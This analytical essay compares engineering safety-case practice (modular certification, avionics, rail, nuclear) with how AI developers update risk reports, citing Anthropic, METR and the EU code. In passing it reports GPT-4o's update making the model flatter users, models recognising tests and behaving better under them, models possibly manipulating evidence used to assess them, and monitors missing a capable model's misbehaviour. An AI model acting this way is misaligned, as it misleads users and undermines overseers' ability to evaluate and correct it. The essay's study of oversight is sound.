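The three researchers applied the main steps to a system made by Scania, the Swedish truck manufacturer, that estimates how much fuel is left and warns the driver when the tank is less than 7% full. They considered adding a display of how far the truck could travel on the remaining fuel. To stay within the limits on processor time and memory, the engineers expected to merge the warning software into the estimation software and use the freed capacity for the new feature.

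Although the researchers had listed this change in advance, it affected three of the safety case's five modules. The merger eliminated one and cast doubt on claims or test evidence in two others. The module for the estimation software, which took over the warning task, presumably needed revision too. The example illustrates how a shared limit can lead engineers to reorganise software across the boundaries in the safety case. It is not a fair test of how well the method can contain changes, because it was simplified and its modules followed the existing software instead of the expected change.

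### Incremental acceptance in civil aviation

In a similar approach from civil aviation, regulators accept a shared computer and its software in stages. Kelly describes an early version in ARINC 651, a 1991 industry guide. The manufacturer would first confirm that the shared computer provided a suitable environment, then that each program worked, and finally that the combination worked. If a program later changed, the manufacturer might need to show only that the program was sound and still followed the rules for using the computer.

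Standards bodies in the US and Europe then wrote joint guidance, known as DO-297 in the US and ED-124 in Europe. In slides from 2003, John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, listed incremental certification among the reasons for wanting the guidance. Another was a different business model, in which a module's supplier would own the evidence about it.

The guidance did not allow regulators to approve an aircraft from its components' paperwork alone. Rushby wrote in *Compositional Certification* that he knew of no strict certification system that endorsed this approach. The FAA certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, and regulators dealt with possible interactions by examining the whole system and the inside of every component. In 2008, Rushby's *Certification Opportunities for IMA* still listed inexpensive re-approval of changed components as a hope for a future version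 of DO-297.

Later work also sought to develop modular approval further. The European Commission funded ASCOS, a project that used modular safety arguments to connect existing approval methods. Roelen, Wever and colleagues, in *Evaluation of certification case studies*, assessed an outline of its approach through four cases. In the US, Georgia Tech's *Open IMA Bridging MOSA for Airworthiness Qualification* proposed in 2023 that integrated modular avionics could help connect the military's preference for modular equipment with airworthiness standards. These projects show continuing interest, but they provide little evidence of how often manufacturers use incremental acceptance or how much it saves them.

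### Objections to the method

A modular safety case takes more work to write, because engineers have to predict changes, identify dependencies and agree contracts before they see any benefit. If this takes an extra 3,000 hours and saves 300 hours on each change that stays inside one module, the modular case has saved as many hours as it added after ten such changes. If only half of all changes stay inside one module, that takes about 20 changes, and more if the others need extra work on the contracts. This calculation would be hard to do for a real project, since many practitioners in de la Vara and colleagues' survey had trouble estimating the effort of even a single change.

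The method also depends on predicting the right changes. The Nimrod's designers could hardly have predicted in the 1960s that it would need air-to-air refuelling for the Falklands War. An unexpected change may affect several modules, and the owner will then have paid for boundaries that do not help. Routine changes, such as replacing obsolete processors, should be easier to predict, though Kelly's example suggests that new hardware is one of the harder changes to contain.

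A deeper objection is that safety is a property of the whole system. Conmy and Bate, in *Assuring Safety for Component Based Software Engineering*, give this as the reason safety-critical industries have poor support for building systems from separately assessed components. Rushby's 2008 slides give an example from February 2005, when two engines on an Airbus A340 stopped near the end of a flight from Hong Kong to London and the crew found some fuel tanks critically low. The aircraft had two fuel control computers and gave control to whichever seemed healthier. Both had faults, and the one it chose could not send commands to other equipment. The backup systems did not take over because the computers indicated that they had not both failed.

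Each of these rules seems sensible by itself. A contract could have required the chosen computer to be able to send commands, but only if somebody had thought of that combination of faults. Components can also affect each other when they aren't designed to interact, as the Nimrod's hot-air duct and fuel pipes did because they shared a compartment.

Kelly addressed interference between programs in a separate module of the safety case, supported by features of the computer that keep the programs apart. This works well for risks such as one program overwriting another's memory, because a single mechanism can protect every program. It works less well for deliberate exchanges of data, which engineers must reassess for each new combination of programs. Stephen Bull, a safety engineer who worked on ASCOS, argues that existing methods can also miss significant interactions between parts of a system.

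Engineers may also leave out a dependency that seems obvious, like the cold river in the pump example. In *Transferable Safety*, a BAE Systems presentation, Fenn (2013) asks how much old test evidence would still apply if the same software ran on a faster processor or was built with a different compiler, the tool that turns code into a working program. The software's functions would be identical, so a list of them would not reveal the problem. On the Cambrian line, a list of dependencies would have had a place to record that the signallers' screen had to be independent of the upload, though somebody would still have had to notice this.

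### Adoption by 2026

In 2020, several of the engineers and researchers who had worked on IAWG's method acknowledged that industry had been slow to adopt it. In *Making Modular Assurance Cases Work Using Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)*, Fenn, Wei and colleagues (2020) hoped that a new standard format for safety cases would help by letting companies exchange modules and connect them more easily.

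Engineers now have better tools for writing modular safety cases than IAWG did. Adelard sells safety case software that supports modules and the contracts between them. But in 2007 Fenn and colleagues listed trained staff and a supportive customer, as well as tools, as outside conditions the method depended on. The regulator or its assessor must also be willing to accept an unfamiliar kind of argument. By 2026 there was still little public evidence that companies routinely used the method to limit re-approval after a change.

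The lack of measured savings may be one reason. A project manager has to pay the extra cost at the start, while the benefit may go to whoever maintains the aircraft 15 years later. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), like Wilkinson, found little evidence of what safety cases of any kind achieve, but whether modular ones save work is a narrower question and should be easier to answer. Engineers could take a system that has both a modular and a conventional safety case, as IAWG's trial computer did, and compare the hours needed to update each for the same series of changes.

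## AI developers that update their models every few weeks

Hitachi and Network Rail took more than four and a half years to put a safer version of one signalling program into use. Google DeepMind released four AI models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Leading AI developers promise to assess major new models before release, and some also publish wider reviews every few months. The most detailed public record comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Outsiders have found some errors and omissions in its reviews, and the company has disclosed others itself.

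### What changes, and how often

An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from data. When a developer releases a model under a new name, the old one usually stays unchanged, and its safety documents remain as accurate as before. Google's four releases therefore do not show that any one model's safety case went out of date, though each release would have made a document covering all of Google's models incomplete.

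Developers also retrain models without renaming them. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, in the year after its launch in May 2024. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update of 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts and impulses. The company had expected the effect to be subtle, so it did not announce the update. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users gave good results, though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

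Developers can also change what users experience without retraining the model, by changing its standing instructions, the tools it can use, the filters that block dangerous answers or the monitors that look for suspicious activity. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one such change. The company paused some higher-risk training of unreleased models for several weeks while it built a new classifier, a program that sorts activity into categories such as safe and unsafe. It also extended its monitoring to most other internal work by its most advanced AI agents. If the new safeguards work, a safety document written before these changes would understate the company's safeguards.

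Changes like these seldom come with a new product name, so people outside the companies cannot count them. Release dates give only a minimum for how often the system changes.

### What developers promise to keep current

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a developer that signs the code must submit a safety report on each of its riskiest models before release and update it as the risks change. The developer must also maintain a framework that describes how it manages risk. The European Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026.

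The version of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July requires regular Risk Reports covering all the company's public models and some internal ones. These reports come closer to a safety case than most AI safety documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses eight numbered claims, some with supporting claims beneath them, to set out the company's argument about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend.

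| Document | What triggers an update | Longest interval | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU model report | Something materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable, such as new abilities, new tools, a new use or a serious incident | Six months, for a developer's most capable models | No six-monthly update if the model is unchanged, if a more capable one is less than a month from release, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed |
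| EU safety framework | A serious incident, or a change that could make the risks unacceptable | One year between assessments | None for the yearly assessment |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | The calendar | Six months | New releases do not require one, and internal models count only if they may pose significantly greater risks than those already covered |
| Anthropic's analysis of a single model | Public release of a significantly more capable model, or a finding that an internal model may pose significantly greater risks | None, but the company has 30 days to publish after such a finding | Models that Anthropic does not judge significantly more capable or risky |

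The EU code is strictest about deliberate changes to a model. If such a change requires a new model report, the developer must finish the report and the risk assessment it relies on before users get the changed model. When something else triggers the report, such as an incident, the developer has a "reasonable" time to finish both.

The exception for a model that will soon have a more capable successor makes sense for a developer that releases one model a year, because it avoids a report on a model about to be superseded. A developer that releases a more capable model every few weeks could use the exception almost continuously. Each new model would still need its own report, but older models, which many customers may still be using, could go without scheduled updates.

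Anthropic's policy allows a longer lag for safeguards. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, the company must keep to the description or record noteworthy departures, generally in a later report. Each report need only be complete up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. A change made just after that date can be left out until the next report, up to six months after the first, and so go unrecorded for about seven months. US nuclear operators can take about 30 months to record a change in the FSAR, but they change their plants far less often.

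Anthropic's trigger for analysing a single model can miss a series of small increases in capability, a weakness like the one in the US nuclear rule on small increases in risk. Anthropic compares each new model with those whose risks it has already analysed in public, including in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. Suppose "significantly more capable" meant scoring 20% higher on some test, and Anthropic released three models, each scoring 10% higher than the last. If it published an analysis with each release, no single increase would reach 20%, although the third model would score 33% higher than the starting point. The scheduled Risk Report should catch the cumulative increase, as additionality is meant to do in the European railway rules.

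OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks rely mainly on triggers. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not address. It covers minor updates only if they bring unexpectedly large gains in ability. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework requires a review of the safety case before external launch once a model reaches a "critical capability level". Under both frameworks, the developer decides how significant its own change is, as aircraft manufacturers and railway companies do.

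### Deadlines and thresholds that move

Anthropic has also changed its deadlines. Anthropic (2026) records in the policy's version history that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit. It then extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. That is a fair reason, because a rushed test may not show what a model can do. But the extension doubled the time a model could go without a new test, and Anthropic has since released new models more often.

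The policy changes almost as often as the models. Anthropic issued a rewritten version on 24 February 2026 and revised it four times by 8 July, about once every five weeks. Some revisions clarified definitions, but the August report lists changes since the previous report to the thresholds for both AI research and biological and chemical weapons. To know whether the risk has grown since February, a reader must therefore check whether Anthropic still measures it against the same threshold.

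The reports also take time to read. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Mowshowitz says that the document is 186 pages long and almost all new. He welcomes how much the company disclosed. But a long report that changes throughout is hard to check before the next one is due.

### The arithmetic of update lag

Suppose a company changes its system at regular intervals and always takes the same time to revise the safety case afterwards. The share of time the case is out of date equals the revision time divided by the interval between changes. If the revision takes as long as the interval, the case is always out of date, because the next change has gone live by the time the company finishes revising the case for the last one.

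| Time between changes | Three-day lag | Four-week lag | Twelve-week lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1% | 8% | 23% |
| Six weeks | 7% | 67% | Always stale |
| Four weeks | 11% | Always stale | Always stale |
| Two weeks | 21% | Always stale | Always stale |

A power station that made one change a year would do respectably if it took four weeks to update its safety case. A developer that made a change every six weeks would have to update its case in about three days to keep it current for the same share of the time. If the developer instead took the seven months that Anthropic's policy allows for some safeguards, about five changes could be waiting for the next report.

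These figures assume that every change affects the argument. If only one in five does, a developer that updates its model every six weeks makes a relevant change every 30 weeks on average, and a four-week lag in updating the case leaves it out of date 13% of the time. Someone still has to assess every change to find out which ones are relevant.

A developer can avoid the lag by finishing revising the safety case before the change goes live, as the EU code requires for some changes, but this delays the release. If assessments take eight weeks and the developer wants to release a model every four weeks, it needs two teams working on overlapping assessments.

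### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the report covered. METR found the report's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version of the report.

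METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, published in May 2026, notes that the report it reviewed did not apply to a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. So when METR finished checking the argument for one model, Anthropic already had another that the argument did not cover.

Anthropic published its next report on 14 August, 30 days after its coverage date of 15 July, which is the longest gap the policy allows. Claude Opus 5 came out after the coverage date. The main dispute over the report was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

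One of the policy's thresholds is met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress, and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, a year would bring an 81-fold gain (nine times nine). Doubling the researchers' output would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because progress also depends on other things.

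Anthropic acknowledged in its public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

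METR's criticism is right, because the uncertainty is much larger than the distance from the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's own later estimate was also about two, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. A company cannot reliably determine that it is just below a threshold with a measurement that uncertain. The public wording was also misleading on the day it appeared, and faster updates would not have helped, because the company had already written the more cautious version.

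METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that the models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. As with most of the discrepancies that Parsons found at Millstone, Anthropic's report was wrong about the system, but the system was not shown to be dangerous.

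Outsiders have few ways to check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

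Anthropic's public position changed quickly in the weeks around the review:

- On 26 October, a draft prospectus for its planned share sale contained no warning that it was close to the threshold.
- On 2 November, an amended prospectus warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing, reports that the company also admitted having failed in the past to notice such an acceleration until after it had happened.
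- On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company said it did not consider that this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.
- On 10 November, a second amendment announced that the company had met the threshold, on the basis of the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress.

Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the last two statements can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. But a customer who read only the system card would have learned less about Anthropic's situation than an investor who read the prospectus a day later.

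The admission about noticing too late matters because a change in the rate of progress is hard to observe as it happens. Engineers need results from several models to estimate the rate, and by then progress has already been faster for some time. The policy therefore lets Anthropic act on what it expects as well as on what it has observed, and the company used that option on 10 November. The change should also bring more outside scrutiny, because above this threshold the company plans to have at least one independent party review its risk reports.

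METR published its lighter review of another part of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), 67 days after the report appeared. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version. METR's fuller assessment of research speed, which drew on internal data and conversations with staff, came out after 83 days. By then, 113 days had passed since the coverage date, long enough for a developer on a six-week schedule to have released two more models. Under the policy, reviewers should comment within 30 days when outside review is compulsory, which may be too little time for checks of this depth.

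### Filters that were off for eleven months

Anthropic disclosed a more basic mismatch in the August report. In May 2025, it first released models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. These classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate the company's models until April 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). About 50,000 people had access and exchanged around 133 million messages and replies with the models.

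Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of their checks were weak. Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of these vendors. It therefore downgraded its February assessment of its safeguards, which it had made while the filters were still off.

A software setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges for review, so it would have been wrong to count them as two separate safeguards. On the Cambrian line, one failed software thread had likewise stopped the upload of speed limits and disabled the check on that upload.

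None of the usual triggers would have revealed this gap, because no model change caused it. The description of the safeguards had been wrong on these platforms since the first day. Updating the document with each release would have repeated the error. Somebody had to check whether the filters were running where the company believed they were, much as an offshore inspector compares the pipework with the drawing.

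Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that people had sent during the affected period and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the models' defences, which left 62. This is reassuring, though how reassuring depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. No power station could run such a check, and Anthropic could do so only because the raw transcripts had survived, unlike the event logs that staff lost while restoring the Cambrian signalling.

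### Dynamic safety cases and driverless cars

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to shorten the lag. Software would link the claims in a safety case to current information about the model. Developers would choose measurable indicators for the claims and set a limit for each. When an indicator passed its limit, the software would identify the claims in doubt, and people would decide how to repair the argument. The paper demonstrates the idea on a template argument about whether a model could help with cyberattacks.

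Suppose a safety case claims that a model cannot break into a certain kind of computer network, because it succeeded in only 2 of 100 attempts. The developer sets the limit at 10, a retrained version succeeds 14 times, and the software marks the claim as doubtful the same day. In Kelly and McDermid's method, an engineer has to notice the challenge before she can trace its effects. Here the software would detect the challenge automatically, as long as somebody had chosen the right indicator.

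Anthropic's experience suggests two ways such a system could fail. An indicator of 1.97 against a limit of 2 would have raised no alarm, although the uncertainty extended well above the limit. The developer would have to set the alarm lower to leave a margin, and the EU code requires safety margins when developers decide whether a risk is acceptable. An indicator would have detected the inactive filters only if it measured whether they were running on every platform. A count of blocked requests might have been low because the filters were off, and been mistaken for a sign of safety.

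The proposal borrows an idea from driverless car safety. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, recommends "safety performance indicators" tied to the claims in a safety case. If the case claims that a car almost never brakes too late for a pedestrian, the operator counts how often it brakes too late and treats a higher rate than claimed as evidence against the claim.

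Driverless car companies also change their software often. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues at the driverless taxi company Waymo, sets out criteria for approving a new version. Under these criteria, the company assesses the risk that would remain if it released each candidate version. Approval depends on evidence about that version, so the company does not have to argue that the change was too small to matter.

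AI developers could copy this approval step more easily than the indicators. A taxi fleet drives enough miles for its operator to see whether minor collisions are becoming more common, and minor collisions are some guide to serious ones. AI developers are trying to prevent disasters that have not happened, so they have to rely on tests and near misses. An indicator based on tests can be precise and still be a poor guide to how a model behaves outside tests.

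### Which industrial methods carry over

Methods that confine the effects of a change, such as contracts between the modules of a safety case, are the hardest to transfer to AI. Retraining adjusts parameters throughout a model, and nobody can yet reliably predict which behaviours will stay the same. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o to make it more helpful, the model began flattering users. After retraining, it is safest to assume that any earlier test result about the model's behaviour may no longer hold.

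A safety case can still partly separate claims about a model from claims about its safeguards. In Anthropic's August report, the first four claims mainly concern what the models can do and how they tend to behave, while the fifth and sixth concern how far safeguards would limit the harm. A better filter should affect only the second group, but a new model affects both, because a monitor that reliably caught the old model's misbehaviour may miss a more capable model's. The separation therefore helps much less with new models than with changes to filters and monitors.

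One supporting claim in the report relies on experience with earlier Anthropic models. The people responsible for the Nimrod reasoned similarly from its 30 years of safe flying. Experience with earlier models is evidence, but its value depends on how much the new model and its training have in common with them, so the company has to judge that similarity again for each new model.

AI developers have a large advantage in testing. They can copy a model exactly, run thousands of tests on the copy overnight, and repeat them after the next change, whereas a nuclear operator cannot stage a serious accident after every modification to see whether the safety systems work. This partly makes up for the difficulty of confining a change's effects to one part of a model, since engineers who can retest everything have less need to prove that most things are unaffected.

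Automatic tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and they cannot replace the slower evidence in these documents, such as staff surveys, expert judgement and outside reviews. After its pause, Anthropic resumed most of the affected training but kept some high-risk parts on hold until people could review them. If the tests take a day and the expert review takes four weeks, the safety case will be four weeks behind the model unless the release waits for the review.

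Unlike pumps and valves, AI models may recognise when they are being tested, and Anthropic lists among the limitations of its report that this may happen more often than it believes. Automatic reruns, however frequent, would not expose a model that behaves better under test. Having AI models check the evidence would save time, and Anthropic included Claude's review of its misalignment assessment in the August report. But Anthropic warns in its policy that more advanced models might manipulate the evidence used to assess them, so it cannot rely on those reviews alone.

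Stricter duties could also cause delays like those from licensing costs at US nuclear plants. If every change to a filter needed a new report first, a developer might leave a known weakness in place for weeks. The EU code largely avoids this, because a change triggers a new report only if it undermines the case that the risks are acceptable, and a straightforward repair should not. The developer must still check that the repair is straightforward, since whoever introduced the setting that switched off Anthropic's filters presumably thought it was harmless.
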